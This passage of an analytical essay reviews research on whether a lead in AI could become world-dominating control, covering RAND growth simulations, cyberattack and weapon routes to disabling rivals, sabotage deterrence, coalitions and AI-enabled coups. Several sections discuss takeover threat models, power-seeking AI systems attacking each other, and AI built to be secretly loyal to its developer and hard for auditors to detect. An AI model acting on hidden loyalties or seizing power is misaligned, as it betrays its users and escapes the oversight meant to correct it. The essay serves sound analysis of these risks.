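The upper limit of 0.5 comes from a calculation based on Forethought's work on automated AI research. Software efficiency had been doubling about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposed that automation would make this four times as fast, that half of the extra progress would count as better technology in the model, and that a quarter of the leader's gain would survive copying:

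0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53.

The figure of one half has some support in studies of what drives AI progress, but the figure of one quarter is just an assumption. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated AI research, though a follower a few months behind would soon do so too.

The model also has a units problem. The 0.53 is how fast the leader would pull away each year, whatever its existing lead, but the model multiplies it by that lead. The calculated and modeled rates match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that ratio, the model makes the leader pull away faster than the calculation justifies.

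This feedback can produce absurdly large gaps. Suppose a three-month head start leaves the leader 13 per cent ahead in technology, which is about average for the simulations, and λx is 0.25, the middle of its positive range. After twenty years, the leader's technology would be about 100 million times as good as the follower's. Under such a rule, a hundredfold income gap is easy to reach. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, fewer leads would widen, and those that did could level off at a very large but finite size.

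In about 28 per cent of all runs, the gap widens more slowly and stays below a hundredfold. The leader's income in these runs is on average 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years, which leaves the leader far from being the only power in the world.

The length of the head start matters less than whether the technology gap reinforces itself. The longest head start, 24 months, puts the average leader 2.7 times ahead in both technology and deployment before any feedback. With fast capital and enough hardware, the leader is then already about seven times as rich as the follower. But a three-month head start, which gives less than a 30 per cent lead in income on the same assumptions, still ends in a hundredfold gap in 39 to 46 per cent of runs.

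### Late countermeasures

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap once the leader was five times as rich. In the policy he calls "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its building of hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented, from its weakest version to its strongest.

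| Policy | With self-reinforcing progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 3–12% | 30–93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Under 1% | 10–19% |

If AI progress reinforces itself, even strong denial usually delays the gap by only about a year, because it mostly slows deployment and hardware while the lead is growing in the technology itself. Starting earlier helps somewhat, and strong denial prevented about a quarter of these gaps when the follower began it soon enough.

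Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This is less clear for the runs without self-reinforcing progress. In those runs, strong denial succeeded about as often at each of the earlier starting points, and at the fivefold mark it succeeded three times as often as weak denial. These percentages also come from only about 80 runs.

Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. If the United States leads, China can restrict exports of raw materials, but it can't decide who buys Nvidia's chips. Strong denial is easier to imagine as an American response to a Chinese lead. In reality, the leader can use such policies too, and American export controls already restrict China in roughly the way the simulated follower restricts the leader.

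The model leaves out third countries, alliances and most institutional responses. Because it has only two blocs, it can't show how two followers could pool their chips and markets against the leader. It also doesn't specify how many controllers there are inside each bloc. Sytsma presents the results as the direction and strength of competitive pressures, not as a forecast.

### Growing faster because you are bigger

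Tom Davidson raises a similar worry for a different reason. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he argues that a country might grow to make up almost all of the world economy without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop that country.

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, which keeps their relative sizes the same if they grow at the same rate. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with

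Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t),

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start and k sets the pace. If one country starts with an economy of 2 and another with 1, the larger is three times as large when k × t reaches 0.25, and eleven times as large when it reaches 0.45. By then the smaller economy has grown by only about 80 per cent. At 0.5, the formula makes the larger economy infinite, so it can describe only part of the process.

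MacAskill and Moorhouse use a related example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, with two economies on the same accelerating curve, one of them a single period ahead:

e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1).

The leader is about 20 times as large as the follower at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2, although the follower is always exactly one period behind. A constant lag in AI capability likewise produces a widening gap when progress speeds up. Ordinary growth can also open large gaps, but more slowly. By one calculation, if the American economy had grown half as fast between 1950 and 2020, it would have ended up about the size of Germany's.

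The RAND simulations largely leave out Davidson's feedback. The closest mechanism they include is income that buys hardware to run more AI. Within Sytsma's parameter ranges, a hardware gap shrinks by at least 9 or 10 per cent each year, while the income it produces adds back at most 10 per cent, so this loop almost always fades without learning or self-reinforcing progress. The small number of RAND runs that reached a hundredfold gap through accumulation isn't evidence against Davidson, because the model mostly rules out his mechanism.

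He also asks whether one company could do it. Suppose a company had a monopoly on frontier AI, acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company's machines would have to double in number every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

Davidson estimates that physical capital would at first take about a year to double after human-level AI. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later came to see faster doubling as more plausible, because explosive progress in AI software might come first and give the company much better AI. He still considers a company less likely than a country to outgrow the world, partly because its own government would have strong reasons to intervene.

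None of this makes a lead permanent by itself. If technology eventually reaches its limits, the leader stops growing and others catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by seizing resources while it is ahead, above all in space, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention ways to do this on Earth, such as exclusive rights to minerals, solar farms on the high seas and very broad patents. But it isn't obvious that a country with 60 per cent of the world economy could take much more than 60 per cent of such resources, especially if its rivals saw what it was doing.

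### Trade, shareholders and catching up

Trade makes it much harder for one country to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy. If the other three-quarters traded with each other and had the same AI, their combined economy would be larger and would grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States alone to about 70 per cent.

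A bloc that cut off the others would lose suppliers as well as customers. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to redevelop ASML's expertise. Davidson thinks a leader might accept even a large loss of output if growth were fast enough to recover it within weeks. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get better terms. But members of a bloc should be wary of cutting others off. If 51 of 100 equal partners can cut off the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might still hold the bloc together, and a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away.

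The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. AI can design a robot, but building it takes factories, materials and, at first, human labor, and most of these are outside the United States. He imagines American AI telling workers in Germany how to convert their existing factories to make robots. Those robots, and any robots they built, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell the AI, the Germans might keep most of the profit, whereas a monopolist could take much more of it. Competition inside the leading country therefore makes it harder for that country to outgrow the others.

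To prevent this, the leader's government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Davidson thinks blocking them would take a large, coordinated effort. He also thinks such an effort is most likely either after a small group seizes power or when allies try to leave authoritarian rivals behind. He is unsure whether it would work.

Investment across borders weakens the link between where AI produces income and who receives it. Suppose the leader's economy produces 100 and the follower's produces 1, but investors in the follower's country own a fifth of the leader's economy. If nearly all income goes to owners, the follower's residents receive about 21 and the leader's about 80, so a hundredfold gap in output becomes about a fourfold gap in income. But the leader's government could tax or confiscate those shares, and a minority shareholder doesn't control the AI. Investment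 can also widen the gap, since foreign savings pay for the leader's data centres and the leader's companies might use their profits to buy factories abroad.

Historically, followers have mostly caught up with technological leaders. Sytsma cites Britain's lead in machinery, which eroded despite active efforts to protect it, and America's lead in semiconductors, which also eroded. Japan and China later grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that others had developed. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. China also receives nearly 70 per cent of AI patents, though the number of patents shows little about their value.

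But catching up has usually taken decades. If a leader grows by 2 per cent a year and a follower a tenth its size grows by 8 per cent, the follower needs about 40 years to catch up. If the leader grew by 30 per cent a year, the follower would have to grow by nearly 38 per cent to catch up in the same time. Copying would have to speed up along with everything else, which might happen if followers can use AI to copy.

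### Do usage and revenue strengthen the leaders?

The RAND model's results depend heavily on β, which measures how much AI improves because people use it. Sytsma says the strength of such effects is "entirely without empirical precedent" and draws β from the whole range between 0 and 1. One of his examples uses 0.05 and another 0.9, and he has no data that favour either.

Most of the research on this loop is theoretical. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models developers that turn usage, such as corrections to computer code, into training data. In simplified notation,

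change in useful data = η × usage − d × existing data,

where η is how much useful data the developer extracts from usage and d is how fast old data loses its value. If usage stays constant, the stock settles at η/d times usage, so a developer with twice the usage ends up with twice the data. Whether this leads to several stable competitors or to one winner depends on whether the feedback exceeds a threshold, much as in Sytsma's model. Depreciation also limits how long a past lead is worth anything. If data lost half its value each year, a developer would have an eighth of its original advantage left after three years without users.

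Customers also learn from usage. According to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a company that builds on one developer's model learns what the model does well and where it fails, and loses some of this knowledge if it switches. That can keep customers loyal without improving the model. More open models can both strengthen and weaken this loyalty, because they encourage companies to invest in learning how to use them but also make more of that work reusable elsewhere. *The Memory Wars* (2025) makes a stronger argument about chatbots that remember their users, comparing a switch to another assistant to an amputation, but it doesn't measure how many people stay for this reason.

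Customers' behaviour looks less like lock-in. Vercel's customers have switched readily between developers, though they use a gateway built to make switching easy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that usage of open models on Hugging Face was highly concentrated before late 2022 and then spread out sharply, as developers outside the largest groups increased their share from 20 to over 50 per cent. But people who download free models have little to lose by trying another. Neither group's behaviour shows how attached ordinary chatbot users are to the chatbot they use.

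Competition among frontier developers is a little more informative about the value of usage data as training data. OpenAI opened the mass market for chatbots with ChatGPT in 2022, yet models from Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken its own. If usage data were as powerful as the higher values of β imply, those companies should have found it difficult to catch up. Usage data could still matter in narrower ways, for example by helping a developer with many programmers among its customers improve its models at programming.

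There is better evidence that AI revenue helps companies buy hardware. Customers pay for much of Anthropic's compute, for example. But leading companies don't need AI revenue to buy chips, since Google can use its advertising profits and SpaceXAI can raise money from investors. Several companies can therefore keep buying chips even if one of them earns much more from AI than the others.

Sytsma's condition gives a rough idea of how strong the hardware loop would have to be to widen the lead. With λx at −0.15, λh at −0.235 and β at 0.5, which are middling values for a world without self-reinforcing progress, the lead widens once μ exceeds about 0.054. In his calibration, that corresponds to spending about 5 per cent of GDP on AI infrastructure. The four largest American spenders plan to invest about 0.7 per cent of world GDP in 2026. That is nearly 3 per cent of American GDP, probably the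 fairer comparison if the United States is the leader. If β were only 0.1, the spending threshold would rise to about 14 per cent of GDP.

The leapfrogging so far doesn't rule out this loop, because the loop may work slowly. In the RAND runs without self-reinforcing progress, a hundredfold gap typically took more than a decade to develop.

Deployment can also help followers through distillation, which the model's equation for technology doesn't show separately. A leader that withholds its best AI system to prevent distillation also gives up the outside revenue and usage data that are supposed to keep it ahead.

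## Could a lead of a few months become control over everyone else?

An AI leader becomes the single controller only if it can force its rivals to stop using and improving their own AI, not just by having better AI than they do. In RAND's simulations, a lead typically took a decade or more to grow into a hundredfold gap in income, so a leader only months ahead would need a much faster way to gain control.

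### Kokotajlo's argument and his own correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that a leader could manage this even if AI progress is gradual. He was answering people who expected something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. In such a "soft takeoff", they said, competitors pick up each other's ideas through trade and theft, so nobody gets far enough ahead to dominate. Kokotajlo accepted their picture of progress but not their conclusion:

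1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
2. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years is worth as much as 30 years were then.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.
4. A company can keep secrets for a few years, though a whole economy can't keep them for decades. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading. But the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first atomic bomb.

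He put the chance that a soft takeoff would leave one project able to take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

The best open-weight models were mostly two to seven months behind the frontier in 2026. If industrial progress became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal a little over three years of progress at today's pace. If it became a hundred times faster, the same lead would equal 33 years. So a lead like today's would reach Kokotajlo's threshold only at about the fastest pace he considered.

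Readers raised several objections. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose picture of progress Kokotajlo had borrowed, agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily. He doubted that a company could, because a company that refuses to sell its inventions earns less and can't buy as many chips as rivals that do sell. Kokotajlo replied that investors or a government could pay for several years of secrecy. Another reader doubted the historical thought experiments, arguing that Germany's army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel, and that the United States failed in Afghanistan with weapons about 30 years ahead of its opponents'.

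Kokotajlo later found a mistake that none of them had spotted. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused the number of secret ideas a leader has with the time its rivals need to catch up. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, it is a year ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

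If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's research speeds up too and its lead in time stays constant. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals get those ideas as well, and the lead shrinks dramatically.

Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument, but he still thought that a short lead would be enough if it lasted. He guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff could probably gain a decisive advantage. When a reader suggested that power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than time, he answered "maybe". If the reader is right, faster progress means that a company seeking control needs a lead of fewer months, but it must still keep the same number of ideas secret.

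### Four routes and the time they take

Beren Millidge writes that a leading AI would have to turn its lead into control before its rivals caught up, so in a close race it might have only a few months.

Millidge thinks a cyberattack would be the fastest route to control. An AI with access to a rival's computers could delete the rival's models or quietly corrupt their training. He believes defenders generally have the edge in computer security, especially if they have their own AI, but he suspects that a vastly more intelligent attacker would be very good at such attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Disabling a company for good is much harder, because a developer with offline copies of its models and its chips intact could start again. The attacker would have to keep getting in.

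New weapons might take weeks to months to prepare. Millidge's example is a biological attack on a rival's staff, which the leader would have to prepare in secret. The defenders would have AI nearly as good as the attacker's and could work openly on protection. Weapons that need factories would probably take longer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

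Millidge doubts that political influence would work quickly enough, because elections are years apart. But a leading AI developer that already had allies in government might not need an election. The Trump administration banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 almost overnight, and it could presumably have banned a rival's model as quickly. Kokotajlo imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, which would be more practical than fighting it.

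Millidge thinks buying up scarce inputs, such as compute and talented staff, would also take longer than a few months. The leader would first have to earn enough to outbid everyone else, including companies as rich as Google and Amazon.

| Route | Millidge's view of the time needed | Is a four-month lead enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | The fastest, but he gives no figure | Possibly, if rivals' security is poor |
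| New weapons | Weeks to months | Possibly, if rivals don't find a defence first |
| Political influence | Years | Probably not, unless officials already in power help |
| Buying up inputs | More than months | Probably not |

A successful cyberattack on a rival's AI project wouldn't necessarily give the leader power over the country that hosts it. If American AI deleted every model in China, China would still have an army and nuclear weapons, and a strong reason to use them before the next attack.

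### Would superintelligence win wars?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks that even nuclear weapons wouldn't save the followers. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he claimed that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and prepared defences, but the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

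Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead of 20 or 30 years, but a lead of four months would equal only a little over three years. For four months to equal 25 years, military technology would have to advance 75 times as fast as usual, and the leader would have to build the new weapons as well as invent them.

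He does say that "mere months" could be decisive, for a different reason. During a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI that roughly matches people from AI that greatly surpasses them. The better AI might then be able to shut down an opponent's military by hacking it, before anyone had built a new army. The Gulf War isn't evidence for this, because the coalition won with large numbers of working weapons. Whether such an attack could work depends on how fast AI improves and how well armies protect their computers.

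Winning battles also doesn't guarantee control of a country. The coalition of 1991 drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, argued similarly in a 2025 reply to Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use Stone Age technology and have fought off every attempt at contact.

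North Sentinel is a weak example, because any modern army could conquer the island if its government didn't mind killing the inhabitants. Mateusz asks whether a country could impose its values without doing morally unacceptable harm, but a ruthless controller would accept much more harm. An AI army would also avoid some problems of occupation, such as exhausted soldiers and voters who want them home. The leader may not need to govern its rivals if it can keep destroying their data centres.

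*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power. Its supporters believe that automated research will make the lead insurmountable, that AI will turn this lead into military superiority, and that the leader can then easily neutralise its opponents. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

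Amadori and colleagues quote one prediction of an insurmountable lead that was specific enough to check. In a pitch to investors, reported by TechCrunch, Anthropic said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Rivals were still catching up at the end of 2026. The prediction could still come true, since the later cycles have hardly begun, but there is no sign of it in the public record.

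Experts disagree about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry about AI that can find submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if superintelligence had devised them. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that people speculating about this question may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a good reason to distrust confident answers, including predictions of dominance.

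### Nuclear weapons

A leader that wants to override a nuclear power has to stop nearly every warhead. Aschenbrenner mentions Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, three would have got through. Even with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each missile, and no single fault that could affect many of them, the chance of stopping all 300 is only

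0.99^300 ≈ 5 per cent.

Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. That may be true, but someone would have to build the factories first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would leave it intact. A cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure would be an example of subnuclear dominance. This kind of dominance could still reduce the number of AI controllers, because a government might not start a nuclear war over a ruined data centre. The leader could then keep its rivals from having advanced AI, but it couldn't dictate everything else they do.

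Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect one American company from another. OpenAI and Anthropic have to rely on their own security and on the American government, which could intervene for either or take control of both.

### Stealing the lead, or breaking it

Followers can steal the leader's models before the leader attacks. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal a copy of an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. But a reader of Kokotajlo's original post doubted that a follower could learn within a few months to use stolen code well, since the leader's engineers would understand it much better.

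Rivals could also sabotage the leader's project. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will respond to any bid for AI dominance this way, with anything from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state expects others to wreck its project, none has much to gain from trying to dominate. They say the AI superpowers are already in this situation.

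Relying on the threat of sabotage seems premature. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what such a threat would require. States would have to agree on, or at least announce, red lines that others can monitor, and have the ability and the will to carry out the threat. Security would have to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other. Governments might also be too slow to develop the necessary methods.

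Better security could make the arrangement less stable. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects become very hard to sabotage through cyberattacks, followers will only be able to threaten physical attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they think either might take the risk if it could see the other side's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion, much as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

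The leader can also sabotage its followers, and its better AI would probably make it more effective at this. The threat of sabotage therefore restrains a leader only if followers can hit its project before it disables theirs. The threat works best against a lead that grows slowly and visibly.

### Can weaker powers unite?

Millidge expects coalitions to be the main obstacle to a leader that doesn't win immediately. In multiplayer strategy games, players usually join forces against anyone who is getting too strong, and the game often settles into two nearly equal alliances.

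Suppose one power has 40 per cent of the world's AI capability and three others have 20 per cent each:

| Leader's opponents | Leader | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| One rival | 40 | 20 |
| Two rivals together | 40 | 40 |
| All three together | 40 | 60 |

The leader can defeat any one of its three rivals, but not all three together if their strengths add up. Chips and robots plausibly add up this way, but the quality of AI is less likely to, because combining three mediocre models doesn't produce an excellent one. The partners would have to share their best model and their methods, which they may have spent years keeping from each other.

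The three rivals might also fail to notice the danger. AI capability is harder to count than missiles, and a leader can keep its best models to itself. If the rivals believe that the leader has only 25 per cent, they have little reason to unite.

Even if the rivals all see the lead, each may prefer to leave the burden of opposing the leader to the others. The leader can exploit this by offering one rival a generous deal. If that rival stays neutral, the leader faces 40 instead of 60, and if it joins the leader, their alliance has 60 against 40. Kokotajlo thought two or three coalitions of similar strength were more likely than a single coalition against the leader. That would still leave several controllers, though the leader's junior partners might not stay independent for long.

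Finally, the leader may outgrow the coalition before it acts. If the leader's capability doubles every three months while its rivals' combined capability doubles every six, the leader catches up with all three together after t months, where

40 × 2^(t/3) = 60 × 2^(t/6), so t ≈ 3.5.

Three and a half months is not long for governments to negotiate an alliance, share their secrets and agree on a plan.

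Coalitions seem more promising against a company than against the United States. The leading American developers have fairly similar amounts of compute, so two or three of them together could easily have more than the largest. But Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance in 2025. If the US government directed all of it, a coalition of every other country would have only a third as much, unless it could cut the United States off from foreign chipmakers.

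### The model in "The Polarity Problem"

"The Polarity Problem", a draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, gives the rule that the leader wins if attack time is less than lag plus defence time. The rule considers only time, not relative strength. How long an AI takes to become powerful makes no difference, because the leader and the follower both go through the same process.

The leader wins if the follower lags by more time than an attack takes to prepare. If the lag is four months and an attack takes two, the follower loses even with an instant defence, because the attack comes before the defence can start. The follower has a chance only if an attack takes longer to prepare than both the lag and the defence.

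Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate this with two sets of made-up averages, each with a little uncertainty:

| Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance of one winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.3% |

They tentatively expect conditions closer to the first row. When both sides invest little in computer security, attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one, the defender has a 1 per cent chance of fixing the one the attacker uses. If both sides find all 100, the defender can fix them all, so large investments in security can favour defence.

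The model is too hard on followers in one respect. It assumes that they can't start on a defence until their own AI is as advanced as the leader's was when it began its attack. In practice, they can fix flaws earlier with weaker AI. If they start h months early, the leader wins only if

attack time < lag + defence time − h.

With a four-month lag, a two-month defence and a three-month attack, the leader wins if h is zero but loses if h is four.

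More elaborate versions of the model also include what the leader stands to gain or lose. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If a failed attack would bring nuclear retaliation, which it values at −500, it needs a chance of more than 93 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack unless failure would be very bad for it.

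Their conclusion changes when there are many AI powers and none is sure who is ahead. A would-be attacker might be attacked first, so defence becomes more attractive. The attacker would also have to defeat every rival to end up as the only power. If it has a 90 per cent chance of beating each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating them all is 59 per cent. With ten rivals, the chance falls to 35 per cent. Close races with many participants therefore favour several controllers in this model, as the optimists hope.

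But the paper is about AI systems that seek power for themselves and can't trust each other to keep bargains. Human controllers of aligned AI have treaties, trade and laws, and a chief executive who attacked a competitor could go to prison. Human controllers might therefore attack less often than the model predicts, though the threat of prison might not deter someone who expected to be above the law afterwards.

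### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This was a much longer lead than any AI developer has now, and the United States didn't use it to stop the Soviet nuclear programme. The monopoly also didn't deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed using the American lead for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States did not attack, and in the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but again held back. These cases suggest that a government can have a large lead, fear losing it and still not attack.

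America's restraint while it alone had the atomic bomb doesn't show whether AI leaders would be equally restrained. The United States had few bombs in the late 1940s and couldn't be sure of winning a war, so its restraint may have had as much to do with weakness as with principle. Stopping the Soviet nuclear programme would have meant open war, whereas a cyberattack on a rival's AI programme might stay secret. Atomic bombs could destroy a city but not police it, whereas an AI leader might be able to police what it conquered. AI might also help design better AI, so the leader's advantage might grow while it hesitated. The leader would also have fewer people to persuade than President Truman, who needed generals and bomber crews to carry out an attack.

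### What would have to go right for the leader

For a modest lead to become control over everyone else, all of these conditions would have to hold:

1. The leader has a capability that its rivals lack, and they can't copy or steal it before the leader acts.
2. It can prepare an attack before they can prepare a defence, including any defence they started early with weaker AI.
3. It has enough chips, weapons or access to rivals' computers to act against all its serious rivals at about the same time.
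4. Nuclear powers can't retaliate, or won't.
5. The followers don't notice in time, or fail to unite or sabotage the leader's project.
6. The controller wants to do it, and nobody whose help it needs refuses.
7. It can stop its rivals from rebuilding afterwards.

If the seven conditions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance, all seven would hold about 8 per cent of the time. They aren't independent, though, because a sudden, secret jump in AI capability would make the first five more likely together. The chance of all seven could therefore be much higher than the product of their separate chances. If progress stays gradual and visible, a four-month lead is unlikely to meet even the first two.

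## Would several controllers be enough to prevent concentrated power?

Even if the optimists are right that nobody gets far ahead of the rest, obedient AI could still leave a small group in control of each country. Such a world would be multipolar, but most people in it might have no more say than they would under a single controller.

### What people lose when nobody needs their work

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argued in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that ordinary people have power partly because others need their labour, which they can withhold and nobody can confiscate. In her article there, *Extreme power concentration* (not the essay of the same title discussed earlier), she mentions that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. With obedient AI, a few people could do something on that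 scale without persuading anyone. Strikes would stop working once people had no jobs to walk out of, and an uprising would face an automated army.

This loss of leverage doesn't depend on how many actors own the AI. Suppose workers receive $55 of every $100 an economy produces and owners receive $45. If automation cuts the workers' share to $10, the owners get $90. Competition affects whether chipmakers, AI developers or their business customers get most of the $90. Competition may also lower prices, so that the workers' $10 buys more, but it doesn't restore the leverage they had when they could withhold labor that owners needed.

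Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse", in which states that live off oil or diamonds tend to neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. But by her rough figures, oil provides 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue, compared with 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. If nearly all state revenue eventually comes from AI, Norway may not be a good guide.

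Political power doesn't rest on labour alone. Pensioners don't work, but they vote and governments look after them. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak argues that a permanent underclass is untenable as long as democracy survives, because voters would make the government respond. Hadshar also expects some redistribution, but she worries that people who live on state handouts will have little recourse if the state later withdraws them. She imagines a future United States where elections continue and candidates compete to offer the best handouts, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

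There may be time to prepare. If AI automates office work first, manual workers could become more valuable for a while and use that leverage to demand stronger institutions.

Rivalry between controllers could hasten the loss of leverage. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar expect competition to push both armies and AI developers towards automation. A government that kept human soldiers because they can refuse orders might fall behind a rival that didn't. A single world power could automate more slowly without that risk, though it might not want to.

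### A coup in a competitive market

Coups are rare in mature democracies, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could change this. A leader could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to that leader. A developer could build AI that is secretly loyal to the developer and serves its official users only until the developer tells it to do otherwise. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

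They think the danger is serious even with several leading AI projects, though significantly greater with only one. Competition between companies doesn't stop access from narrowing inside each of them. Today many employees can use a developer's best models. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict access, but a chief executive could demand an exemption. Once AI does the research, the company may no longer need many of the employees who would have noticed what the executive was doing. If this happened at five companies with similar models, control of those models could rest with just five people.

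Having several suppliers protects a country better against some plots than others. If four companies each supply a quarter of an army's AI, a chief executive who has secretly corrupted one company's systems controls a quarter of the army, while a head of state whom all four systems obey controls all of it. Hadshar points out that a head of state's power grab needs no gap in capability between AI companies. It needs only a government that insists on personal loyalty and companies that don't join together to refuse.

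Even against secret loyalties, more suppliers help only if a plotter needs most of the army. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others:

| | One supplier | Four suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the army is enough for a coup | 5% | 19% |
| A coup needs three-quarters of the army | 5% | 0.05% |

The scenario in the first row is plausible, because some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions after the plotters persuaded other forces not to intervene. But rival suppliers could inspect each other's systems. Forethought warns that secret loyalties will be hardest to detect when the auditors have much weaker AI than the developer, and such a gap is less likely if several developers have similarly capable AI.

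It recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that AI follow the law even when a leader orders otherwise. Leaders may resist, and a head of state who is also the lawful commander of the armed forces can plausibly argue that the army's AI should simply obey.

### How several controllers become one in effect

Governments and companies can reduce the number of controllers even if no one wins the AI race. In a fictional scenario in *Extreme power concentration*, a company called Apex AI is the first to automate AI research, in 2029, and competitors in the United States and China follow within months. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking a merger that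 would give Apex and another company 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. Apex never gets far enough ahead to shut out its rivals, but power still becomes concentrated in the United States, with competition with China as the justification.

Companies could also stay separate and collude. In a simple textbook model, n equal companies share a monopoly's profit. One that cheats takes all the profit for one period and gets nothing afterwards. Sticking to the deal pays if

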